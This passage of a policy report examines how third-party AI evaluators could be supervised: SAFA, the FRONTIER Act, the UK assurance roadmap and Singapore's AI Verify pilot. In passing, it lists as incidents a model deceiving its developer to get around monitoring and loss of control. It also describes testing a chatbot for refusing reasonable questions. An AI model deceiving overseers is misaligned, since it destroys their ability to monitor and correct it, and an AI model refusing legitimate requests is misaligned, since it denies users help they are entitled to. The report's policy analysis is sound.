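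Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted". According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but the finding that FINRA labeled no firms is still hard to dismiss.

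FINRA is also an odd model for supervising evaluators, because it regulates firms that sell financial products, not the auditors who check companies' accounts. A closer precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, treats the choice of regulatory model as less important than the details. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *美国拟建新AI监管机构* (2026), they worry that industry funding could turn the body into a certification department for the companies it is meant to check. They are also concerned that its tests would produce intelligence the government would want to classify, a problem FINRA has never had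 to handle. They recommend separating standard-setting from evaluation and making AI evaluation an independent profession with its own norms.

### The companies' own plan

For a while, the federal government seemed likely to set up such a body. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one under the SEC and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

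Some of the opposition came from other technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) also names Jensen Huang of Nvidia as an opponent, and adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

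The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing the body before Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for coordination in September. OpenAI confirmed the discussions on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the planned body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

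SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also certify auditors, which nobody in the United States does yet for frontier AI. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the federal testing center.

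SAFA would keep much less of FINRA than Hassabis proposed:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's body | SAFA, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first; later, frontier models must pass to enter the US market | Undecided |
| Government's role | SEC approves most rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight, by an agency Hassabis does not name | None |
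| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |

SAFA's certificates would have no legal force, so they would matter only if somebody insisted on them. The three founders could do that by promising to hire only certified auditors under the accord, but they would then be choosing from auditors approved by a body they had created.

According to 李, the working group has considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, as a scientific adviser, though it had not approached everyone on its list. She would bring expertise, but the head of one evaluator would then be advising the body that certifies its competitors.

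### Regulatory markets and SB 813

The other group of proposals goes back to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In the summary given by Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the government would set the objectives and licensed private regulators would compete on how best to achieve them. Developers would have to buy services from one of these regulators.

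For example, the government might set a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen. One licensed regulator might have biologists question the model for a month, while another might rely on automated attacks and inspect the developer's filters. The developer would choose between them, and the government would check whether each regulator's clients stayed within the limit.

These regulators would compete on their tests as well as on price, whereas the laboratories that OSHA recognizes all apply published standards. Competing on tests could lead to better methods, which the field badly needs, but also to tests that are easier to pass.

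Fathom, an advocacy group, calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). A Fathom staff member says in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that he and his colleagues developed the model a decade ago.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to write the idea into law. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification was optional, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, and so a strong reason to take part. That protection would also have made an undeserved certificate more valuable to a developer, because the certificate could have weakened an injured person's claim. The bill did not become law in 2025.

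Other states have taken up parts of the idea. The Washington Examiner article mentions bills, studies and pilots "from California to Connecticut". The Illinois legislature took a slightly different approach in SB 315, which it passed in 2026. The bill's main distinguishing feature, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, is a requirement for independent third-party audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

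The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It then sorts developers by size, using their figures for the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows that framework.
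- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It is also subject to assessment by a licensed IVO.

The annual audit covers only whether a company keeps to its own framework, so it has the same weakness as the accord's "operating as intended". The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here is, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in principle, but nobody can estimate either with much precision, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

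A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would get problems fixed. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if, for example, the IVO's plan was misleading, its methods had become obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

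An IVO could keep its license in that last case if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had ignored it. This gives even an IVO that hopes to be rehired a strong reason to report bad news. It would probably also lead IVOs to write long, defensive lists of recommendations.

The bill is weaker on payment. A developer may not hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it may pay the auditor for its work. The Under Secretary would write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs later. The computing threshold is also weak because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with computing below the threshold, the law would not cover them.

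OpenAI backed the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior executive endorsed the bill's requirement for outside reviews. The bill appeals to developers partly because it would create a single national standard for audits and reporting, to prevent what Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls "a patchwork of state regulations".

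The bill has not become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A separate bill to require safety reviews stalled in the Senate on 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord.

### Amodei's outline

Amodei has gone further than Hassabis in asking for government power. In July he wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. Under this legislation, the government could also block risky training, and a developer might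 have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The power to block training would address a common complaint about outside evaluation. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators find. Under Amodei's plan, which is still an outline rather than a bill, a resident evaluator who found a serious problem could report it to an agency able to act on it.

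### Whether competition would raise quality

Supporters of licensing expect competition to make evaluators better. Policy Gradients writes that the FRONTIER Act would create "a free market of verifiers and auditors", attracting engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government institutes. Each verifier would build a track record. Fathom also welcomes a "competitive marketplace". A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases says IVOs make the system "adaptive in a way static rules never could".

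If developers choose their verifiers, verifiers will compete to give developers what they want. When a risk falls mostly on other people, a developer may want only a quick, cheap pass, so competition could favor the most lenient verifier that still has a license.

There is good evidence that this happens in other fields. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they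 audited polluted less.

Defenders of regulatory markets reply that the government would measure outcomes and withdraw licenses from verifiers whose clients did badly. But outcomes alone are a poor guide to catastrophic risks, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose that each client of a lax verifier has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a strict verifier has a 0.1 percent chance. If each verifier has three clients, the lax one still has about an 86 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years, compared with 98.5 percent for the strict one. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers the licensor would probably see no catastrophes among either verifier's clients.

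Smaller incidents are more common and would give the licensor more information. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes stolen model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But a count of reported incidents can be misleading, because a company with better monitoring will find more of them. A verifier that pushed its clients to improve their monitoring might look worse than one that didn't.

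The Gujarat experiment suggests that a better method is to repeat some of the verifier's work. Government testers could re-examine a sample of the models an IVO had passed, or hide a known flaw in a test system and see whether the IVO found it. The bill would let the Under Secretary revoke an IVO's license before its verified models hurt anyone, because the license depends on whether those models are safe enough. But the Under Secretary would need staff able to judge that, and the federal testing center's budget is small.

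Withdrawing a license is also harder when there are few verifiers. If there were only three, an official might hesitate to withdraw one's license because its clients would be left with two choices, both perhaps fully booked. There could be few verifiers at first, since the bill requires independence from the AI industry and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked in it.

Competition is therefore more likely to raise quality if developers don't choose their own verifiers. The government could assign verifiers at random from the licensed list and pay them from a levy on developers. Verifiers would still compete to get on the list and stay there. Developers would lose some of the benefits of a market, such as the freedom to pick the firm that knows their systems best, but verifiers would lose most of their incentive to be lenient.

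### The charge of regulatory capture

*AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December, reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The term refers to a regulator coming to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In July, Sacks had seen merit in Hassabis's proposal and thought it better than direct government regulation.

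One version of the charge is that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This objection is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act, because only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need an IVO. The cost would fall on the companies accused of seeking an advantage, and startups would pay nothing. The objection is stronger against Hassabis's proposal, which defines frontier models by their benchmark scores. A small open-source developer that built a very capable model would eventually have to pass the same tests as Google. That may be right if the model is equally dangerous, but the tests would burden the small developer more.

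The other concern is that the companies will write weak rules for themselves, which exempting startups does not address. SAFA is the most vulnerable to this because its three founders would create the body that defines a frontier model, sets the standards and certifies the auditors. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could shut competitors, especially open-source developers, out of writing the standards. A licensing office inside the Commerce Department would be formally more independent, but it would still need technical advice from the companies and could come under the same political pressure as the testing center.

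Some of the plans' opponents have commercial interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and could lose sales if a standards body slowed them down, and Meta competes with all three of SAFA's founders. The accusation fits Amodei's plan less well than it fits SAFA, because a company that wanted a regulator it could control would be unwise to ask for one that could stop it from training its next model.

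## The United Kingdom's program to build an AI assurance industry

Most of the American proposals are about who should supervise evaluators, but the British government has put more effort into increasing their number. It treats AI assurance as an industry that employs people and could export its services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a program to help that industry grow. The program covers AI across the economy, while the UK AI Security Institute concentrates on the most advanced models. No general British law requires a company to have its AI audited.

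Officials often compare AI assurance to cyber security. An earlier UK government report put the cyber security industry at 43,000 full-time workers and nearly £4 billion in 2019, and predicted that AI assurance would also become "a significant economic activity in its own right".

### The size of the industry

DSIT hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the market. Contracts Finder (2023), a government database, lists the contract at £159,725, from November 2023 to March 2024. DSIT published the results in November 2024 in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), along with a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews, and focus groups with 35 members of the public.

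Frontier Economics estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK and together employed 12,572 people. It put their gross value added (GVA), which is roughly the value of a firm's output minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms, at £1.01 billion. Relative to the size of each country's economy, the British market was bigger than those of the United States, Germany and France.

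Only 84 of the 524 firms specialize in assurance, and they account for £360 million of the total. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified businesses and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The services include training and consulting as well as technical tools for assessing AI, so a firm that never tests a model could still be counted. The study left out nonprofits and universities because they don't sell commercial services, so it would not include a British equivalent of METR.

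DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 but also mentions 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which it attributes to the same research. The smaller number may exclude foreign companies that operate in Britain, but DSIT does not explain the difference.

The two documents differ far more about the future:

| Source | GVA in 2035 | Assumption | Growth this implies from 2024 |
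|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2024 market study | £6.53 billion | The market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years | About 18.5 percent a year |
| 2025 roadmap | £18.8 billion | Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption | About 30 percent a year |

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the lower figure extends the recent trend and allows for many of the market's current problems persisting. The higher figure assumes that far more organizations will use AI and therefore need to have it checked. That is a reasonable way to think about demand, but DSIT did not publish the calculation with the roadmap. DSIT also described the result inconsistently, writing in the roadmap's foreword that the market could reach "over £18.8 billion" and in a statement to Parliament the same day, *Roadmap to trusted third-party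 AI assurance* (2025), that it could reach "as much as £18.8 billion".

For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added (GVA) of the British AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. On the higher projection, AI assurance in 2035 would be worth about 60 percent more than the entire AI sector was in 2024. This isn't impossible, since the sector's GVA had doubled in a year, but the projection is a poor basis for planning because its method is unpublished. The lower projection is better supported, but it also assumes that a young industry can keep up its early growth rate for another 11 years.

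### Four obstacles and their remedies

DSIT had promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 but published it on 3 September 2025. The roadmap identifies four obstacles to a good market in third-party assurance.

Customers can't easily judge the quality of assurance providers. Some organizations already issue certificates that are supposed to show competence in AI assurance, but none of these organizations is accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. The tools may be faulty too. The World Privacy Forum found that 38 percent of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used measures that could result in harm. DSIT's remedy is to develop a recognized profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics.

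**Skills.** An assurance provider may need staff who understand machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, and smaller firms report trouble finding and keeping them. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, a British data science and AI institute, found that providers train auditors in-house because suitable courses are expensive and often impractical. DSIT wants a framework setting out the skills each role requires, and would then decide whether to invest in training.

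**Access to information.** Companies may refuse to show auditors their data or models to protect trade secrets. Others don't know what an auditor needs, or have never kept the relevant records. DSIT plans to map the information that different services require, from a few documents to full access to a model's inner workings, and to use this map for guidelines on what clients should share. It promised to "explore levers" for putting the guidelines into practice but did not name any.

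**Innovation.** Assurance methods have to keep up with AI models, and DSIT thinks the market gives investors too little reason to fund new methods. It therefore announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, mainly for tools that address the risks of highly capable systems. In an earlier competition, DSIT gave four teams a total of more than £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias.

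### Certifying people, methods or firms

DSIT considered three ways for assurance providers to prove their quality. A retailer that uses AI to sort job applications, for example, might hire a 12-person firm to check the software for bias.

- Professional certification or registration would cover the analyst who does the work.
- Process certification would cover the firm's method for carrying out bias audits.
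- Accreditation would cover the firm itself, after UKAS had assessed whether it was competent, impartial and consistent.

Professional certification might keep out an analyst who doesn't understand statistics. Process certification might expose a method that ignores disabled applicants. Accreditation might disqualify a firm that had also sold the software to the retailer. None of the three would certify the software itself, because DSIT considered product certification outside the scope of the roadmap.

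DSIT chose to start with people because it thought certifying methods was premature. Best practice is still changing, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree when they don't. A firm with a certified method would also find it harder to adopt a better one. Many audits combine several methods to suit one client, which makes them difficult to certify. Certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cyber security products, which found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost.

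Accrediting AI assurance firms was difficult because UKAS needs standards to assess them against, and few exist. The firms also offer such varied services that one set of requirements would be hard to write. In September 2025, UKAS was still developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO 42001. ANAB, its American counterpart, had accredited its first such certifier a year earlier.

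A profession was easier to start because DSIT could copy the one in cyber security. The UK Cyber Security Council already has a standard for judging the competence of staff, with specialisms within the profession. DSIT still thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body, so it decided to begin with the code of ethics and the skills framework. A certificate or register could follow, perhaps for auditors first, since auditing is relatively mature.

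The roadmap is not entirely consistent about this choice. DSIT writes that professionalization has the greatest potential in the near term, but it also suggests that accredited certification of firms' management systems may be "the most feasible way" to raise their quality in the same period. The two measures could run together, and a firm's management system could include rules on conflicts of interest that no individual employee can impose.

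Starting with individuals is practical, but it does the least for independence. A qualified analyst may still work for a firm that gets most of its income from one client. Enron's auditors were qualified accountants, but that did not make them independent. A code of ethics could require analysts to disclose such ties or refuse the work, but a voluntary code can't do much about an employer that ignores it.

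### Britain's consortium

Britain, like the United States, has set up a consortium. DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it.

BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists eight founding members: BCS, UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute researches the social effects of AI. The consortium's main tasks are to write the code of ethics, develop the skills framework and map the information that assurance providers need.

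NIST's consortium works on ways to measure AI systems, whereas the British consortium works on standards for the people who measure them. The British skills framework would be more useful to a graduate who wants to become an AI auditor, and NIST's outline of a testing standard would be more useful to an auditor who needs a consistent definition of "validation." Assurance needs both kinds of work because an audit is reliable only if the test is sound and the auditor reports the results honestly.

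Large AI developers take part directly in NIST's consortium, but none is a founding member of the British group. Industry advises the British group through a separate group led by techUK, a trade association whose members include companies that build, buy and use AI. This gives developers less direct influence over the code, though techUK can still argue for terms that suit developers.

Some of the members have a commercial interest in the outcome. BSI sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* it welcomed the roadmap as a reflection of its members' "long-standing recommendations". BCS's chief executive, who is also the consortium's vice chair, wants the new profession to hold "world-class registrations and certifications", which BCS would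 be well placed to provide. Professional bodies commonly help set the entry requirements for their fields because they know the work, but they also gain if more people need their certificates. The Ada Lovelace Institute, as a research body, has less commercial interest in the outcome.

### Progress by late 2026

techUK held an event on 28 September 2026 to review the roadmap's first year. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work on the consortium's three main products was "underway", and the sector still had no agreed skills framework or professional body. Together with DSIT's contract notices and NPL's announcements, this gives a fairly clear picture of the program:

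| Measure | Planned timing | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Not specified | At work since June |
| Code of ethics | Consortium's first year | In development |
| Skills framework | Consortium's first year | In development |
| Map of information needs | Consortium's first year | In development |
| Professional certificate or register | After the code and framework | No scheme yet |
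| Innovation fund | Applications from spring 2026 | Not yet open to applicants, by techUK's account |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Contract from April 2026 | Official launch scheduled for 10 November |

The consortium's first year runs until June 2027, so its products were not late. The fund is harder to assess. In January 2026 the government announced that NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, would run a new Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million of public money. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls the center "a central pillar" of the innovation fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes it as part of the £11 million.

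If the center's budget comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 is left for everybody else, roughly the size of the earlier competition on bias. But techUK planned to discuss in September what the fund "should prioritise as it opens for applications", and OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry updated in July, still listed the full £11 million as money to be spent. techUK's review of the year mentions no grants to private firms.

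DSIT awarded NPL the four-year contract without a competition. In the published contract details, DSIT stated that competition was absent for technical reasons and that there was no reasonable alternative. The choice is defensible, since private firms have little reason to develop measurements that all their rivals can use. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) also tasks the center with helping companies develop and validate new assurance products. But the largest known payment in a program to build a private market has gone to the national laboratory.

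The sums are small. The contract averages about £2.6 million a year, which must cover both research and support for a whole industry. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than ten times the innovation fund.

### Whether better supply creates demand

Frontier Economics identified four reasons why the assurance market is smaller than it could be. DSIT's program deals well with two of them. Buyers often cannot judge the quality of what they buy, and a respected certificate would help. Providers, clients and standards bodies also find it hard to agree on common practices, and a consortium can bring them together.

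The third reason is uncertainty about the AI market. DSIT's study found that companies were unsure how British rules would apply to AI in future and how they would fit with foreign ones. A company that expects new rules next year may put off buying an audit until it knows what the audit must cover, and a code of ethics for auditors doesn't specify that.

The last reason is that assurance benefits people who don't pay for it. If the retailer pays for a bias audit, much of the benefit goes to job applicants, most of whom it will never employ, so it will tend to spend less than the audit is worth to everyone. Better auditors may make the retailer more willing to buy an audit, but they don't remove the mismatch between who pays and who benefits.

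Frontier Economics suggested incentives for companies to use assurance, among other policies. The roadmap contains no subsidy, tax relief or purchasing rule for this purpose. It also does not mention AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool in DSIT's 2024 study that DSIT hoped to build into government procurement. Building it into procurement might have pushed suppliers to examine their own practices, though it would not have required an outside auditor.

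In November 2024, a member of Parliament asked the government what role it thought legislation would play in driving the assurance market. The government replied that assurance helps companies show they comply with existing and future rules, and that it intended to introduce binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It did not say whether those requirements would include an outside audit. The roadmap does not mention the requirements.

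Some evidence suggests that the market can grow without a legal duty. DSIT's study counted 84 specialist firms, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, although a more thorough search may explain part of the increase. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors want evidence of assurance before they fund a company, that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. These are plausible sources of demand, but techUK, a trade association, gives no figures for them, and some of its members sell assurance.

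The increase in specialist firms also came before the roadmap, so it can't be credited to DSIT's program. There is no newer count to show whether the program has worked, and techUK and BCS were still quoting the 2024 estimates in mid-2026.

Other evidence suggests that rules matter a good deal. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, which are among the most heavily regulated industries. DSIT also cites research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, which suggests that more British customers seeking assurance are looking to foreign laws, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. If the retailer also hired staff in New York City, it might have to buy an audit whatever it thought of the benefits. Some of the demand for Britain's assurance industry may therefore come from foreign laws.

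The comparison with cyber security is weaker here than officials suggest. A company with poor cyber security may lose its own money and data to criminals, so it has a strong reason to pay for protection. An unfair hiring tool, however, mainly harms the applicants it rejects, who may never find out why they were rejected.

In July 2024, four months before DSIT's study appeared, the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, proposed a more forceful policy. *Assuring growth* (2024) called for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards. It also called for £50 million for prizes and other payments to developers of assurance technology, made only if they met specific technical goals.

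Setting a date for mandatory standards would give firms a reason to hire auditors before the law took effect, and a three-year wait would give standards bodies time to prepare. But the standards might still not be ready, and companies would then have to pay for weak audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute favors a milder option. It suggests that policymakers could subsidize the uptake of certification schemes, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

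DSIT's approach will probably be most useful to companies that already want assurance but can't find a provider they trust, such as a bank looking for someone to check its fraud detection software. The approach is unlikely to do much for people whom a company's AI could harm but who have no say in what the company buys.

### Growth and rigor

A government that wants an industry to grow may be reluctant to make its firms' work harder. DSIT judges the market largely by its number of firms, jobs and GVA, all of which would rise if new auditors opened, even if their work was careless. Strict accreditation might close some firms and lower these figures. In its 2024 study, DSIT promised that its measures to support third-party assurance would not be "overly burdensome" or restrict the market's growth. Barring firms from auditing software they helped design would restrict some firms' growth, but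 also make their audits more credible.

The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful after researchers changed who chose and paid them. The British roadmap does not propose changing either.

The government responds that growth depends on trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said when the consortium launched that people "need to be able to trust" AI if they are to benefit from it. On this view, customers will stop paying for assurance if it proves worthless, so quality and growth support each other. The government can also point out that DSIT could have claimed an early success by quickly introducing a quality mark for audits, but waited because the standards behind the mark were not ready.

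That answer works best when customers can recognize bad assurance, but DSIT's focus groups suggest that the public often can't. Participants cared about who did the checking, and one wanted "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff". But many didn't want the details of an assessment and looked for a familiar brand, a recommendation or a certification mark. A lenient mark could therefore sell as well as a strict one until a serious failure exposed it.

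## Singapore's testing tools, foundation and assurance sandbox

Singapore's government started with testing tools, while Britain's program concentrates on the people who sell AI assurance. The government has built testing software that any company can use, and it introduces organizations that use AI to firms that can test it for them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the country's technology and media industries, leads this work, and participation is voluntary.

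### What AI Verify does

IMDA released AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, for an international pilot in May 2022. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, the framework covers 11 widely accepted principles, including fairness, robustness, data governance and human oversight. IMDA consulted companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines while developing it.

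Suppose a bank wants to check a model that approves or rejects loan applications. An employee runs the toolkit on the bank's own systems, so customers' data can stay there. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* says the employee first designs the report or picks a template, which determines the tests and checks the bank must complete. The employee then uploads the model, chooses a measure of fairness, and runs technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness.

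The employee then completes 11 checklists with 85 criteria in total, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. For each criterion, the employee answers yes, no or not applicable, and can describe the evidence or give reasons. "Yes" is supposed to mean that the bank has documents to prove it meets the criterion. The toolkit combines these answers with the test results in a summary report, which the bank can show to shareholders or customers.

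The report has no pass mark. It might show that the model rejects women more often than men, but it would not set a limit on the acceptable gap. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows either self-assessment or independent assessment. If the bank assesses itself, it picks the fairness measure and completes the checklist itself, which makes this a first-party check. The toolkit is therefore most useful to a bank that wants to find its own weaknesses.

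### The foundation and Project Moonshot

In June 2023 Singapore launched the AI Verify Foundation to draw on programmers and companies around the world, according to TechNode Global's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. Its first premier members, who set the direction of AI Verify's development, were IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. It had more than 60 general members early on and about 200 member organizations by May 2025.

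The original toolkit could not test generative AI. In 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing applications built on large language models. Users can run benchmarks and automated red-teaming, in which software generates the attacks, and then produce a standardized report. IMDA has since extended AI Verify's process checks to generative AI.

### The crosswalk with NIST

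A company that operates in both Singapore and the United States may want to follow both AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. IMDA and NIST have jointly produced a crosswalk, a document that matches the items in one framework to the closest items in the other. The first version came out in 2023. The second, from May 2025, covers NIST's supplement on generative AI.

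For example, AI Verify recommends that organizations regularly test their systems for safety and possible harms. A company with records of such tests could use the crosswalk to find which parts of NIST's guidance those records also support. This saves paperwork, which serves a stated aim of reducing industry's costs.

The AI Verify Foundation describes the crosswalk as a way for businesses to meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries". "Obligations" is too strong, since both frameworks are voluntary. The crosswalk also can't improve the testing itself, so if the company tested carelessly, its records would be equally weak evidence under either framework.

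### The pilot of 2025

In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together 17 organizations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain and the United States. Some participants found their own partners, and the foundation matched the others, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

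The tester had to be a different organization from the one that built or deployed the application. It also had to test the application, not just the language model inside it. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals.

The report does not describe fees. At least some testers seem to have worked for free, because the foundation's later guidance mentions firms that did. They had commercial reasons to do so, since the pilot introduced them to possible customers and published descriptions of their work.

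Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were available to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Most served an organization's own staff. Five of the pairings show how much the tests varied:

| Application | Tester | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's visitor chatbot | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Refusing reasonable questions | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |
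| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Fairly AI | Unfair bias | Outcomes compared by sex and race |
| Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to clients | PwC | Inaccuracy | Rates of invented and contradictory statements |
| Synapxe's health chatbot | AIDX | Unsafe content | Points for blocking requests outside its policy |
| Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Resaro | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates, amounts and instructions were present and correct |

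Inaccuracy was a priority risk for at least 15 of the 17 applications. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except for general risks such as toxic content, because a public set of questions can't show whether a chatbot answers correctly from a company's own documents. They usually had to find or create their own test data, and 13 of the 17 pairings found this difficult.

Grading the answers was hard too. Human experts judged results in 13 of the applications and language models in 14, or the reverse (the report's text and table swap the numbers). A language model can grade thousands of answers quickly, but people have to check that it grades them well. They also have to agree on what each criterion means. "Faithfulness", for instance, can mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. A chatbot that invents details the source doesn't contradict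 would pass only the second test.

### A hospital tests its summaries

One application in the pilot resembled the note-summarizing software that a hospital might buy. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built a tool that summarizes reports of colonoscopies and of the tissue removed during them, and recommends follow-up monitoring based on American medical guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the tool.

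The hospital worried that a summary would get a clinical fact wrong or depart from the guidelines. It also wanted to know whether it could trust its existing automatic score, a general measure of summary quality. Such a score may weight every fact equally, so a summary could score well with the wrong number of polyps, an error that might make it useless to a doctor.

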